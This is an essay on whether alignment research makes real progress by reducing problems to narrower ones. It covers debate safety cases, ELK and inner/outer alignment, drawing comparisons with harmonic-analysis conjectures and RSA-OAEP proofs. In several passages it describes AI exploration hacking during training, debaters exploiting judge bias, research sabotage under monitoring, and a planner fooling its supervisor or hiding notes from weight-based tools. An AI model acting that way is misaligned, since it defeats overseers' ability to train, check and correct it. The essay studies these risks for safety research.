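An AI could hold back through exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to use heuristic explanations to find out why training has stopped improving, which would make the safety case depend on ARC's unsolved problem. They leave the space for evidence of stability blank.

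They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts. The theorems treat the judge's answers as correct by definition, but real judges have biases that a debater could exploit. Researchers can test judges on mathematics, where they know the answers, but judges who do well there might do worse on questions that nobody can check.

The last claim rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, and the AI takes 10,000 actions in a session with an error rate of 0.1%. It would make about 10 mistakes, too few for sabotage even if all of them were deliberate. If one bad action were enough, the argument would fail. Buhl and colleagues admit that their low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

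*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques." A forum summary with the same title condenses the list of requirements further, stating that debate solves outer alignment if developers also have exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. This account of the remaining problems is much clearer than the one ARC had for ELK. But it doesn't show how hard those problems are, and exploration hacking alone could account for most of the difficulty.

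*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a more general criticism of alignment safety cases, which is that AI researchers have tended to write them after development, as justifications. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies less strongly to the debate sketch, because the sketch specifies how to train the AI and how to keep checking it in use. However, it covers only research sabotage in detail, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre to similar arguments.

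### What happens when models debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training leads to the kind of play the theorems describe. They trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, as prover and estimator. The models debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and larger models judged the debates. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, because the theory requires the estimator to respond well to whatever the prover is doing. The models still didn't learn to argue truthfully. Either the prover exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or the models settled into play that conveyed no useful information.

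Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't just due to the models' size, but results from a model with a billion parameters are weak evidence for that. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained it to be accurate rather than to win, so the experiment didn't quite match the game in the theorem. Still, it bears directly on the first claim of the safety case, and the result is discouraging.

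Stronger models have done better at simpler tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes experiments in which a weaker model judges a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems after reading a critic's arguments. Debate helped when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and with similar pairs of Gemini and Qwen models. It didn't help judges that only summarized the critic's reasoning, or those that were already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones. One opening speech from the critic worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. The theorems rely on many rounds that narrow a dispute, so these gains are evidence for the value of a good critic more than for the theory.

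*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success fell in all four games as the system grew stronger. This is worrying because debate is meant to oversee AIs much more capable than their judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records judges' views beforehand to separate the effect of debate from what they already believed. Debate helped human judges correct their judgments, especially those who started out unsure, but it did not do the same for weaker AI models. This is encouraging for human judges but less so for the safety case, which relies on an AI to simulate them because people don't have time to judge every debate.

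### If debate worked

Some people argue that solving debate would solve alignment, because anyone with a truthful AI could ask it what the right thing to do is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate researcher Julian Michael rejects this argument as a motte and bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim and then relies on a much bolder one.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that debate would give people access to everything the AI knows, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that debate works, and its counterexample still holds. A reporter could simulate a person who has heard an honest debate, and that person would miss a theft that relied on something people couldn't learn by any competitive method.

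Suppose Bob has learned from millions of videos that a certain flicker usually precedes tampering, but can't explain why. Alice says the diamond is safe and gives familiar reasons that the judge can check. Bob correctly says it isn't, but he has no argument to break into steps. The theorems don't help him, because they cover only questions that an argument ending in human judgments can settle.

Barnes and Christiano had already drawn this distinction in 2020. They thought that a model can know things through step-by-step reasoning or by learning from data, and that debate mainly checks the reasoning. They were considering other ways to trust what models learn from data, including "learning the prior", the idea behind imitative generalization. Christiano's work on that idea led to ELK, so ELK addresses a problem that debate did not solve.

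Debate theorists have recently returned to the same problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from learning facts that people haven't, and that learning should therefore be central to the theory. Buhl and colleagues expect the problem to arise in AI research itself, where a good researcher's sense of which experiment to run next may be hard to justify step by step.

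## How reductions have fared in mathematics and cryptography

The reduction for debate comes with a proof, but few others in alignment research do. Mathematicians and cryptographers prove reductions all the time, and Christiano draws encouragement from their fields. In *My research methodology* he compares his search for failure stories to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Researchers only gradually turned these stories into exact definitions, such as semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message reveal nothing about its contents to anyone without the key.

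Christiano admits that the match isn't perfect. A theorist can list every point and edge of a difficult graph, such as two dense clusters joined by only two edges, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. Most work in theoretical computer science also leaves the informal stage quickly. He thinks this is partly a matter of taste, and that too few people have tried his approach to alignment to say that it is taking unusually long.

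### A tower of conjectures

A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. A disc of diameter 1 is an example, but in 1919 Abram Besicovitch found Kakeya sets in the plane with zero area. One way to build them is to cut a triangle into thin slices from its top corner and slide the slices over one another, so that they overlap but still point in all the original directions. With 2^ℓ slices, the area is about 1/ℓ. A million slices (ℓ = 20) give an area of roughly 1/20, and halving that area takes about a trillion slices.

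The Kakeya conjecture says that the shrinkage is always slow, in any number of dimensions. If one thickens the segments to a width δ, the volume they cover must shrink more slowly than any fixed power of δ. Three other conjectures are about waves:

- Stein's restriction conjecture, from the 1970s, treats a function as a sum of waves and limits how large the part with one particular wavelength can be.
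- The Bochner–Riesz conjecture says how gently one has to fade out the shortest waves if the sum of the rest is to approximate the function well.
- The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says that a wave can focus very sharply for an instant but not over a stretch of time.

The local smoothing conjecture concerns how large a wave gets on average over time. If size is measured in a way that gives extra weight to peaks, a two-dimensional wave whose finest ripples have frequency N can, at the worst moment, be about N^(1/4) times as large as it was at the start. That is 10 times if N is 10,000. According to the conjecture, the factor averaged over one unit of time grows more slowly than any power of N.

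Sogge (2026), in *The Work of Hong Wang*, sets out how the four conjectures fit together:

local smoothing ⇒ Bochner–Riesz ⇒ restriction ⇒ Kakeya

The local smoothing conjecture implies Bochner–Riesz, which implies restriction, which implies Kakeya. Each implication is a theorem and holds separately in each dimension. Sogge proved the first in the paper that proposed local smoothing, Jean Bourgain proved the last in 1991, and Terence Tao proved the middle one in 1999.

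Waves are linked to line segments because a wave can be made of narrow beams, each travelling along a segment. If some Kakeya set were much too small, one could take many beams that start out apart, one in each direction, and aim them so that they all ran together through a tiny region. The beams would overlap along much of their length, causing a lasting pile-up that local smoothing rules out.

### Thirty-five years later

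OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of local smoothing on 26 October 2026. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version was ready the next day. According to 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), the proof covers every dimension and relies on a newly constructed differential equation. The other three conjectures followed immediately in the cases that were still open.

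| Conjecture | Proved in two dimensions | In three | In four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | 2019 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Bochner–Riesz | early 1970s | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Restriction | 1974 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Kakeya | 1971 | 2025 | October 2026 |

Before October 2026, the implications between these conjectures hadn't settled any of them in any dimension. In two dimensions, mathematicians had proved the other three long before Sogge proposed local smoothing. In three dimensions, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture directly, in three papers totaling more than 300 pages. Anyone who judged the reduction by its results in September 2026 would have called it a failure, but it fully succeeded a month later.

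This is some comfort to researchers whose reductions have produced nothing so far, but ARC can't wait 35 years. Local smoothing also had an exact statement, so an AI could search for a proof and a computer could check it. Nobody can state ontology identification that way. The matching sampling principle comes closer but isn't fully formal either.

Researchers usually hope to reduce a problem to an easier one, but local smoothing looked harder than the conjectures it implies. *From rotating needles to stability of waves*, a survey from around 2000, calls it "extremely strong", and *On local smoothing estimates for wave equations* (2025) reports a general belief that it is strictly harder than restriction. Local smoothing implies Kakeya, so proving it would be one way to prove Kakeya. Guth (2022), in *Decoupling estimates in Fourier analysis*, instead took the implication as a warning. Kakeya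 was then open in three or more dimensions, so Guth concluded that the full local smoothing conjecture "remains out of reach" there.

A stronger statement can be easier to prove, as in Wang and Zahl's work on Kakeya sets. They cover a Kakeya set with thin tubes that point in different directions. To repeat the argument at a smaller scale, they zoom in, but then many tubes may point in nearly the same direction, and the argument no longer applies. They therefore proved a stronger theorem, which requires only that the tubes don't crowd too densely into any box, because they could carry this condition from one scale to the next.

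Some reductions work in both directions. The mathematician Rogers showed that a version of local smoothing for the Schrödinger equation, which describes quantum particles, is equivalent to a form of the restriction conjecture. The two problems are therefore equally hard, and the new one is a redescription in the strictest sense. The redescription may still be useful, because methods developed for one problem may carry over to the other.

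Wang and Zahl also began with a special case, as ARC did with ontology identification. In the "sticky" case, tubes that point in similar directions also lie close together. This looks like the worst case, since it should allow the tubes to overlap the most, and researchers had singled it out by 2000. Sogge calls solving this case arguably the most significant step in the proof. Wang and Zahl needed two more papers to handle tubes that weren't sticky, which they did by exploiting the way stickiness failed.

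They also had a counterexample to guide them. The corresponding statement over the complex numbers is false, and the known counterexample has the main features of a sticky set. Any proof therefore had to use a property of the real numbers that the complex numbers lack. ARC hopes its counterexamples will be similarly useful, but it has no theorem showing what a solution to ELK must use.

### Proving that a code is secure

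Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that nobody can break a scheme. They prove instead that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard:

1. Suppose that an algorithm A breaks the scheme.
2. Build an algorithm B that hides an instance of the hard problem inside a message and gives the message to A.
3. When A breaks the message, B uses the result to solve the hard problem.
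4. Nobody knows how to solve that problem, so presumably nobody has an algorithm like A.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is based on such a problem. In a toy version, the sender cubes the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The message 5 becomes 26, because 125 = 3 × 33 + 26. Real keys use a number with hundreds of digits in place of 33, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation without that number's prime factors.

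RSA isn't secure by itself, though. Anyone can multiply 26 by 8 and take the remainder, which is 10. Because 8 is 2³, the result is the encryption of twice the original message, which also happens to be 10. If the message was a bid in an auction, a rival could double it without reading it. A good scheme must also withstand a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker can have any encrypted message decrypted except the target. Against plain RSA, the attacker would ask for the decryption of the doubled message and halve the answer.

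### Seven years with a gap in the proof

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway's *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (1994) proposed a remedy called OAEP, which scrambles a message before encrypting it. Below, G and H are public functions whose outputs look random, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits, giving 1 wherever they differ.

1. Add a row of zeros to the message m.
2. Pick a random string r, and compute s = (m with zeros) ⊕ G(r).
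3. Compute t = r ⊕ H(s).
4. Encrypt s and t together with a function f, such as RSA.

The recipient reverses these steps and rejects the message if the zeros are missing. Bellare and Rogaway's proof applied to every f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Many cryptographers thought it ruled out all chosen-ciphertext attacks, and an industry standard included the scheme with RSA in 1998.

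Victor Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), pointed out that the proof didn't cover attackers who ask for decryptions after seeing their target. Shoup also showed that no proof of the usual kind could cover them for every f. Suppose f leaves s in plain view and hides t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of t without knowing what they are. Such an f is still hard to reverse, because t stays hidden. The attacker does the following:

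1. Flip some bits in the message part of s. Call the pattern of flips Δ, and the result s′.
2. Flip the hidden bits of t wherever H(s) and H(s′) differ.
3. Ask for the new message to be decrypted. The changes cancel when the recipient computes r, so the zeros are intact and the recipient returns m ⊕ Δ.
4. Undo the flips in Δ and read m.

In the terms of ARC's game, Shoup was the breaker. His counterexample showed that the general claim was too broad, but it didn't break OAEP with RSA, because RSA doesn't reveal s. Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues repaired the proof for RSA the same year in *RSA-OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, by showing that finding s alone is about as hard as reversing RSA completely. The standard could keep the scheme, but the guarantee was weaker. An attack that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gives a way to reverse RSA that works only about once in a million,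 or a little less often.

Also in 2001, James Manger found that software following the standard might reveal at which step a decryption had failed. For a 1,024-bit key, an attacker could read a message using a little over a thousand of these hints. The attack did not expose an error in the repaired proof, but some software violated the proof's assumption that a recipient who rejects a message doesn't give a reason.

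### How much a loose reduction guarantees

A reduction can be correct and still guarantee very little. Suppose the best way to solve the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the proof turns an attack that takes T steps into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ × T. Then

2⁶⁰ × T ≥ 2¹²⁸, so T ≥ 2⁶⁸

A machine running a trillion steps per second would take about 10¹⁹ years to run 2¹²⁸ steps, but only about nine years to run 2⁶⁸. A thousand such machines could run 2⁶⁸ steps in less than four days. The proof doesn't rule out an attack this fast, though that doesn't mean one exists.

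Losses of this size occur in real proofs. In an early proof for one kind of digital signature, algorithm B must guess in advance which of the attacker's calculations will lead to the forgery. If the attacker makes 2⁶⁰ calculations, B is right once in 2⁶⁰ attempts. Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a proof in which the loss depends on the number of signatures the attacker has seen. With 2³⁰ signatures, the guarantee rises to 2⁹⁸, though the scheme is unchanged.

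Otherwise, designers who want a guarantee that breaking the scheme takes 2¹²⁸ steps have to base it on a problem that takes 2¹⁸⁸ steps to solve, which makes keys longer and encryption slower. A similar loss could make an alignment method uncompetitive, and the fragility factor in the debate theorem is such a loss.

Even a tight reduction depends on the assumption that the underlying problem is hard. OpenAI's October announcement also included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says, roughly, that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the hypothesis supported many claims that other computing problems are too hard to solve quickly. The reductions behind those claims are still valid, but they no longer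 support them.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticized the whole approach in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007, first circulated in 2004). They argued that the word "proof" suggests a certainty that these results don't provide, and preferred the term "reductionist argument". OAEP was one of their main examples, since an error in a prominent proof of its security had gone uncorrected for seven years. They also objected to loose reductions that guarantee little at the key sizes people use. In later work they questioned proofs based on unfamiliar problems that few people had studied.

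That last complaint resembles the worry about redescription in alignment. If the "hard problem" is little more than a restatement of breaking the scheme, the proof may be correct but gives almost no reason to trust the scheme. Factoring is a better basis because mathematicians had looked for fast ways to do it for reasons unrelated to the scheme.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood theoretical cryptography and that their criticism rested on philosophical mistakes. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell make a more practical case for proofs in their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*. They argue that designers who relied on intuition produced many schemes that others later broke, and that users can at least see what they are relying on when definitions are exact and assumptions are stated.

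The history of OAEP gives some support to both sides. For seven years people trusted the proof more than they should have, and they adopted a standard partly because of it. But the proof was also exact enough for Shoup to find the missing case and for others to repair the argument for RSA. Koblitz and Menezes seem right about how people used proofs, but that is a reason to read proofs more carefully rather than to do without them.

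### Should cryptography make alignment researchers pessimistic?

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai asked why the analogy with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai. Dai had experience in the field, having written Crypto++, a widely used cryptographic library.

Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, theorists can easily describe hypothetical attacks on practical systems, and the systems stay vulnerable mostly because people don't prioritize security. He expected that even a layperson with a theory background, like him, could quickly find attacks that a given security proof didn't cover.

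Christiano then suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, by comparing a theoretical model of it with a modern implementation. The proof might have no important weakness, one that people already knew about, or one that would take a layperson moderate effort or an expert a lot of effort to find. Christiano guessed that somebody already knew of a weakness. If not, he thought a layperson could probably find one, and that nobody had because nobody cared enough.

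SSH's history gives each of them some support. In 2009, Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson published *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*. They could recover 14 bits of a message with a probability of about 1 in 16,000, and they explained why the existing security proofs didn't cover their attack. As Christiano expected, the weakness lay in something the proofs left out. But experts found it years after the first proofs, in software in use around the world, which is closer to the subtle, surprising failure he said might change his mind.

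Dai also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs" before letting an AI become superintelligent. Christiano said he would want proofs of whatever key properties can be proved, along with demonstrations of how the system could fail if an assumption were wrong. He also wanted developers to test the system on hostile inputs and deliberately make its training worse in ways that ought not to matter. This plan would do more to catch failures like the one Manger found than a proof alone.

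Christiano doubted the analogy mainly because attackers already exist in cryptography, while alignment is more about not creating one. He wasn't sure the two games behave the same way. This is a fair point about training, but it applies less well to a trained model that might already be deceptive.

A more important difference for judging reductions is that those in mathematics and cryptography are exact, while most in alignment are not. Shoup could identify the missing case because cryptographers had defined what an attacker is allowed to do. ARC's researchers had no similar definition to settle their dispute over false alarms. It was also clear how much of the Kakeya conjecture was left once OpenAI's models had proved local smoothing, but if someone solved ontology identification, researchers would still have to work out how much of ELK remained.

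## What separates progress from redescription

Researchers can ask the same four questions of every reduction, but the answers vary a great deal:

| Reduction | Would solving the narrower problem solve the broader one? | Is it more precise or easier? | What would remain? | What came of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment to ELK | Perhaps most of it, by an informal plan | More precise | Inner alignment, scoring futures | Many ideas and experiments, no solution |
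| ELK to ontology identification | No, it is a special case | More precise | Between 50% and 95% of ELK | Counterexamples, no solution |
| ELK to anomaly detection | Perhaps | Not clearly | Finding explanations | Mostly on hold |
| Preventing rare catastrophes to matching sampling | Only with further conjectures | Both | Trained networks, real data, a detector | A theorem and an algorithm for random networks |
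| Judging hard questions to judging one step of a debate | Yes, under a theorem's conditions | Both | Training, human error, knowledge learned from data | Several theorems, mixed experiments |
| Kakeya to local smoothing | Yes, by proof | Apparently harder | Nothing | Solved after 35 years |
| Security of RSA-OAEP to the difficulty of reversing RSA | Yes, by a repaired proof | Simpler and better studied | Attacks the proof leaves out | A standard that survived |

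Debate and matching sampling, the two alignment reductions with the most precise targets, are the ones that led to theorems. ELK is closer to what people want from an aligned AI, but nobody has proved much about it. This is partly unavoidable, because proving a theorem about a problem requires stating it exactly. A theorem is therefore good evidence that researchers have found a problem they can work on, but weak evidence that they have made alignment easier.

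The remainders range from nothing for Kakeya to an unknown amount for ontology identification. Local smoothing also shows that a reduction can lead to progress even when the new problem looks harder than the old one, so a bad answer to one question doesn't rule out progress.

Some critics object to the practice itself, whatever the details of a particular case.

### Two problems that may be harder than one

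The best-known way to split the alignment problem is into outer and inner alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms for networks that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on some objective. Such a network's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on, because training only selects for good results on the training examples.

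Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for anything red, and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may skilfully go to a red object instead of a door.

Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the developers want, and inner alignment means making the network's own objective match the training objective. If both matches are exact, the network's objective matches what the developers want, so these two subproblems are linked to the original problem more tightly than most in alignment research. Hubinger and colleagues add that developers may not need inner alignment if they can prevent networks from becoming optimizers.

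An agent can do what its developers want even when both outer and inner alignment fail. Suppose the developers want the agent to reach doors but mistakenly reward it for touching anything red, and it learns to look for doors anyway. Outer alignment fails because the reward doesn't match what the developers want, and inner alignment fails because the agent's goal doesn't match the reward. Solving both problems therefore requires more than aligning the agent does, and the extra requirements could be hard to meet.

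Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that splitting alignment this way makes it much harder. He criticizes a plan in which developers find an objective that captures what people want and then train an AI to care about nothing else. Such an AI would search for anything that scores well, including plans that score well without being what people want. Turner is 95% confident that any objective will give some inputs high scores they don't deserve. He notes that nobody has found a safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a strawberry, which suggests to him that the difficulty comes from the scoring rather than from the complexity of human values.

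He also thinks developers don't need such an objective. He compares training to carving a statue, where the chisel doesn't have to look like the finished work. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws. Similarly, a person could watch an AI through one-way glass and press a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. The AI could fool the watcher with a convincing fake display, so this reward isn't safe to maximize. But if training happens to produce an AI that cares about gold coins, that AI has no reason to build the display.

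Turner points out that people aren't inner-aligned. The brain's reward system shapes what they care about, but they don't live to maximize its signal. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save his friends, for example, isn't trying to maximize reward. Turner concludes that the only process known to produce human values is one that proponents of the inner/outer split would call a failure.

His criticism applies to the cake plan, which ends by training an AI on a reward that should be safe to maximize. It applies less to ELK itself, because developers would benefit from an honest report of what an AI expects to happen even if they never turned the report into a reward.

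In the AXRP interview that Turner quotes, Christiano had already described outer and inner alignment as the two steps of one particular strategy and doubted that the eventual solution would have a separate piece for each. He saw the outer problems more as stepping stones. After reading a draft of Turner's essay, he added that the reward doesn't have to capture exactly what people want, as long as the AI can't predict where the two differ.

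Hubinger has conceded that the terminology presumes one way of building an aligned model, and has called this the biggest mistake he and his co-authors made in formulating it. He still thinks developers should worry about rewards that an AI could fool. Under a looser definition he gave Turner, the AI only has to end up with the goal the reward describes. Turner objects much less to this version. Hubinger replied that, in practice, developers would still need better rewards to rule out an AI that likes silver coins too, and perhaps to discourage deception. He also kept the two terms as headings in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

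Another researcher, David Dalrymple, tried to repair the split. He agreed with Turner that inner alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient, since an AI with the right goals could still destroy the atmosphere by accident. He proposed replacing it with a condition on behaviour:

1. Find a scoring function such that any AI that does nearly as well as possible on it behaves acceptably.
2. Find an AI that does nearly as well as possible on it, including in situations that never came up in training.

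Together, these imply that the AI behaves acceptably, whatever its internal goals are. This is still more than alignment requires, but Dalrymple thought it might be easier to achieve. The scoring function would need a mathematical model of the world, and if that model were a neural network, he expected developers to need ontology identification to say what counts as good within it. Because his plan is quite different from ARC's, this is some evidence that ontology identification is a real part of the problem, not a result of how ARC divided it.

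Turner's argument works well against treating outer and inner alignment as two requirements that every solution must meet, but it doesn't show that alignment is easier without them. One reader accepted that rewards don't directly determine an AI's goals, but took this to mean that developers have even less control than they thought. Another had always used the distinction to find flaws in proposals, which seems to be its best use, and was surprised that anyone treated the two as separate problems to solve.

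### Where did the difficulty go?

Splitting a problem can also hide the difficulty in whichever part nobody is examining. In 2018 Yudkowsky made this kind of objection to Christiano's work on amplification, which then relied on AIs that imitate people. Christiano had answers to particular objections, but Yudkowsky thought each answer made some other difficulty worse. He couldn't find one consistent version of the scheme in which everything worked at once.

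One of his examples is an AI that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily check that the program solves the cube. It is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to transmit phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have that person's aims and no others. But Yudkowsky saw trouble whichever way the developers turned:

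- Exact imitation takes an AI with all of the person's abilities and more, so the developers would already need a very powerful AI that they could trust.
- A rougher imitation takes less ability, but may differ from the person in ways that nobody notices, so the guarantee disappears.
- The developers could train a million AIs and compare their predictions to catch the dishonest ones, but this might cost a million times as much.

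Christiano replied that he had never counted on exact imitation and agreed that a millionfold overhead was unacceptable. He hoped to catch hidden side effects with a smarter overseer that had some insight into the AI's thinking. He also wanted to identify situations where the AI was especially likely to behave badly. He said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

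These two hopes closely resemble ELK and low probability estimation, both of which remain unsolved eight years later. That gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that the difficulty was only moving around. But in 2018 the hopes were a few sentences in a reply, and researchers can now test proposals for each problem against specific cases.

Yudkowsky accepted partial progress. He thought it reasonable for researchers to have ideas that solve some problems and create others, as long as they keep a map that clearly marks the big unsolved areas. He called a direct attack on any one difficulty an unusual accomplishment, and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

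Christiano set a demanding standard for his critics in *Prize for probable problems*. He said he already knew of plenty of possible problems and wanted arguments that his approach would run into insuperable ones. A convincing argument would have to rule out every possible fix. By this standard, showing that a difficulty has moved three times isn't enough, because it might disappear the fourth time. The standard is fair for deciding whether to abandon an approach, but it does little to help judge whether the approach is making progress.

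Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, went further in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), arguing that most plans assume the central problem away. He expects AI to reach a point, which he calls the sharp left turn, where its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. He discusses ELK in an imaginary conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and warns that he may be misrepresenting people.

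Soares has two main objections to ELK. One is that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as humanity's technological knowledge accumulated in its culture rather than its genes. Developers who spotted bad behaviour might then be unable to train it away. The other is that the AI might invent concepts that its reporter can't translate. If the reporter improved just as quickly, developers would have to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

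The first objection is close to what Christiano and colleagues call learned optimization. They had mostly postponed this problem, though they hadn't assumed it away, so Soares's criticism of where the effort was going had some merit.

The second objection looks a lot like ontology identification. Soares praises Wentworth for trying to identify an AI's concepts in a way that still works when the AI changes how it models the world. Christiano and colleagues regard Wentworth's version of the problem as essentially equivalent to theirs, so it is odd that Soares sees his work as addressing the hard problem and theirs as avoiding it.

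In the comments, Christiano said that ARC often considers AIs whose abilities extend far beyond their training. Such an AI might have a causal model that stays accurate everywhere, reason through longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. ARC asks whether a proposed method would extend equally far. If not, ARC adds the gap to its list of problems. Christiano had found real problems this way, but none that looked fatal. He asked Soares to describe a specific computation on which ELK would fail.

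Wentworth objected that describing the problem concretely may itself be the hard part, so researchers who work only on what they can already describe may never reach it. He would rather look for similar failures across many strategies and work out what they have in common. Christiano said this was much like what ARC does, but that there was no such pattern for the sharp left turn. He said existing strategies fail for simpler reasons, and he knew of none that fails only because of a sharp left turn.

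Christiano was right to ask for a specific failure, since otherwise nobody can check whether a method prevents it. Still, his own history suggests that Wentworth deserves some sympathy, because Christiano had discussed hard cases for amplification years before he understood why it needed fundamental additions. Matolcsi's later "passes the buck" complaint is the more useful kind of criticism, because he could name the network to which the difficulty had been moved.

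### How would anyone know?

Researchers who can't measure their progress may mistake activity for progress. In December 2022 Christiano discussed this on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour argued that people are bad at breaking abstract concepts such as intelligence or alignment into manageable parts without plenty of quantitative feedback, and gave psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples. He said people are also bad at agreeing about such concepts, so funders can't easily tell which alignment research is good. Alfour expected 1–5% of AI investment to go to alignment, while Christiano expected 5–50%, but Alfour's greater worry was that the money would achieve little.

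Christiano thought feedback was easier to get. Researchers can almost certainly reproduce reward hacking in the lab and measure whether a remedy works. He gave better than even odds that they can study deceptive alignment the same way, if it turns out to be a problem. Many approaches also depend on abilities that researchers can test early. For example, if a plan requires understanding a network's internals, researchers can test whether they understand today's harmless networks. They can also favour methods that have no particular reason to stop working just as AI becomes dangerous.

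Alfour doubted that lab results would carry over. An AI with internet access might start keeping notes online, and tools that look only at its weights would miss them. He also imagined two AIs, a planner and a supervisor, that can both handle plans for the next day. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and fools the supervisor. Christiano replied that this story skipped the crucial step, because whatever improved the planner should also improve the supervisor, which he pictured as another part of the same model. He said his own research was about the exception, where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use. That exception is the problem ELK addresses, so the two had at least identified the assumption that mattered.

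Most of Christiano's examples of feedback come from experiments and show how to test a method. Testing a reduction is harder. The breaker can tell the builder that a proposal fails, but not whether the next one will be closer to working. A long run of counterexamples looks much the same whether researchers are approaching a solution or making no progress.

Researchers also have incentives to be optimistic about their own field. A commenter on Soares's post worried that alignment had acquired a class of experts whose salaries and social standing depend on believing that their problems are good and tractable. ARC has partly addressed this by paying outsiders for proposals and recommending Matolcsi's critical posts to its readers. But much of ARC's research takes months to learn, and outsiders can't judge it until they understand it.

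ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a better kind of feedback. If researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program to check one, finding explanations would become a search with an easily computed score. The search might be very hard, but the score would show how well it was going. ARC still lacks that definition. For random networks, it gets much the same benefit by comparing its estimators with sampling.

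### Four links at 70%

Informal reductions become much less convincing when researchers chain them together. Suppose that a method for explaining networks would give developers an anomaly detector, that the detector would solve ELK, that a solution to ELK would provide a good reward, and that the reward would produce an aligned AI. If each link is 70% likely to hold and the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is

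0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Someone who finds every step fairly convincing should therefore expect the whole argument to have about a three in four chance of failing, even after researchers have learned to explain networks. For the whole argument to have a 70% chance of succeeding, each step would need a chance of about 91%. Proofs avoid this loss of confidence. The three implications that lead from local smoothing to Kakeya are all certain, so the combined implication is certain too.

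But 24% can be badly wrong, because it depends on the links being independent, on there being only one route, and on nobody repairing a broken link. Changing these assumptions gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One chain of four independent links | 24% |
| Links partly share a cause | 36% |
| Links all hold or all fail | 70% |
| Fixing one link tends to break another | As low as 0% |
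| Two independent chains to the same goal | 42% |
| One chain, with a 50% chance of repairing each broken link | 52% |

Links partly share a cause if, for example, they all depend on how orderly trained networks are. Suppose there is an even chance that networks are orderly, and each link has a 90% chance of holding if they are and a 50% chance if they aren't. Each link still has a 70% chance of holding overall, but the chance that all four links hold is now 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or about 36%.

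Yudkowsky's objection to amplification supports the opposite view. He thought developers could fix each part only by making another worse. If each of four parts fails in 30% of cases and the failures rarely overlap, at least one part may fail in every case. Each part could then look fairly good on its own even though the whole plan can't work.

Two independent chains raise the chance to 1 − 0.76², or 42%. ARC's diagram has several routes from explanations to alignment, but they aren't independent, since all of them need explanations. If there is a 70% chance that researchers can find explanations, adding more routes can't raise the overall chance above 70%. This is one way to quantify Vaintrob's complaint about how much depended on explanations.

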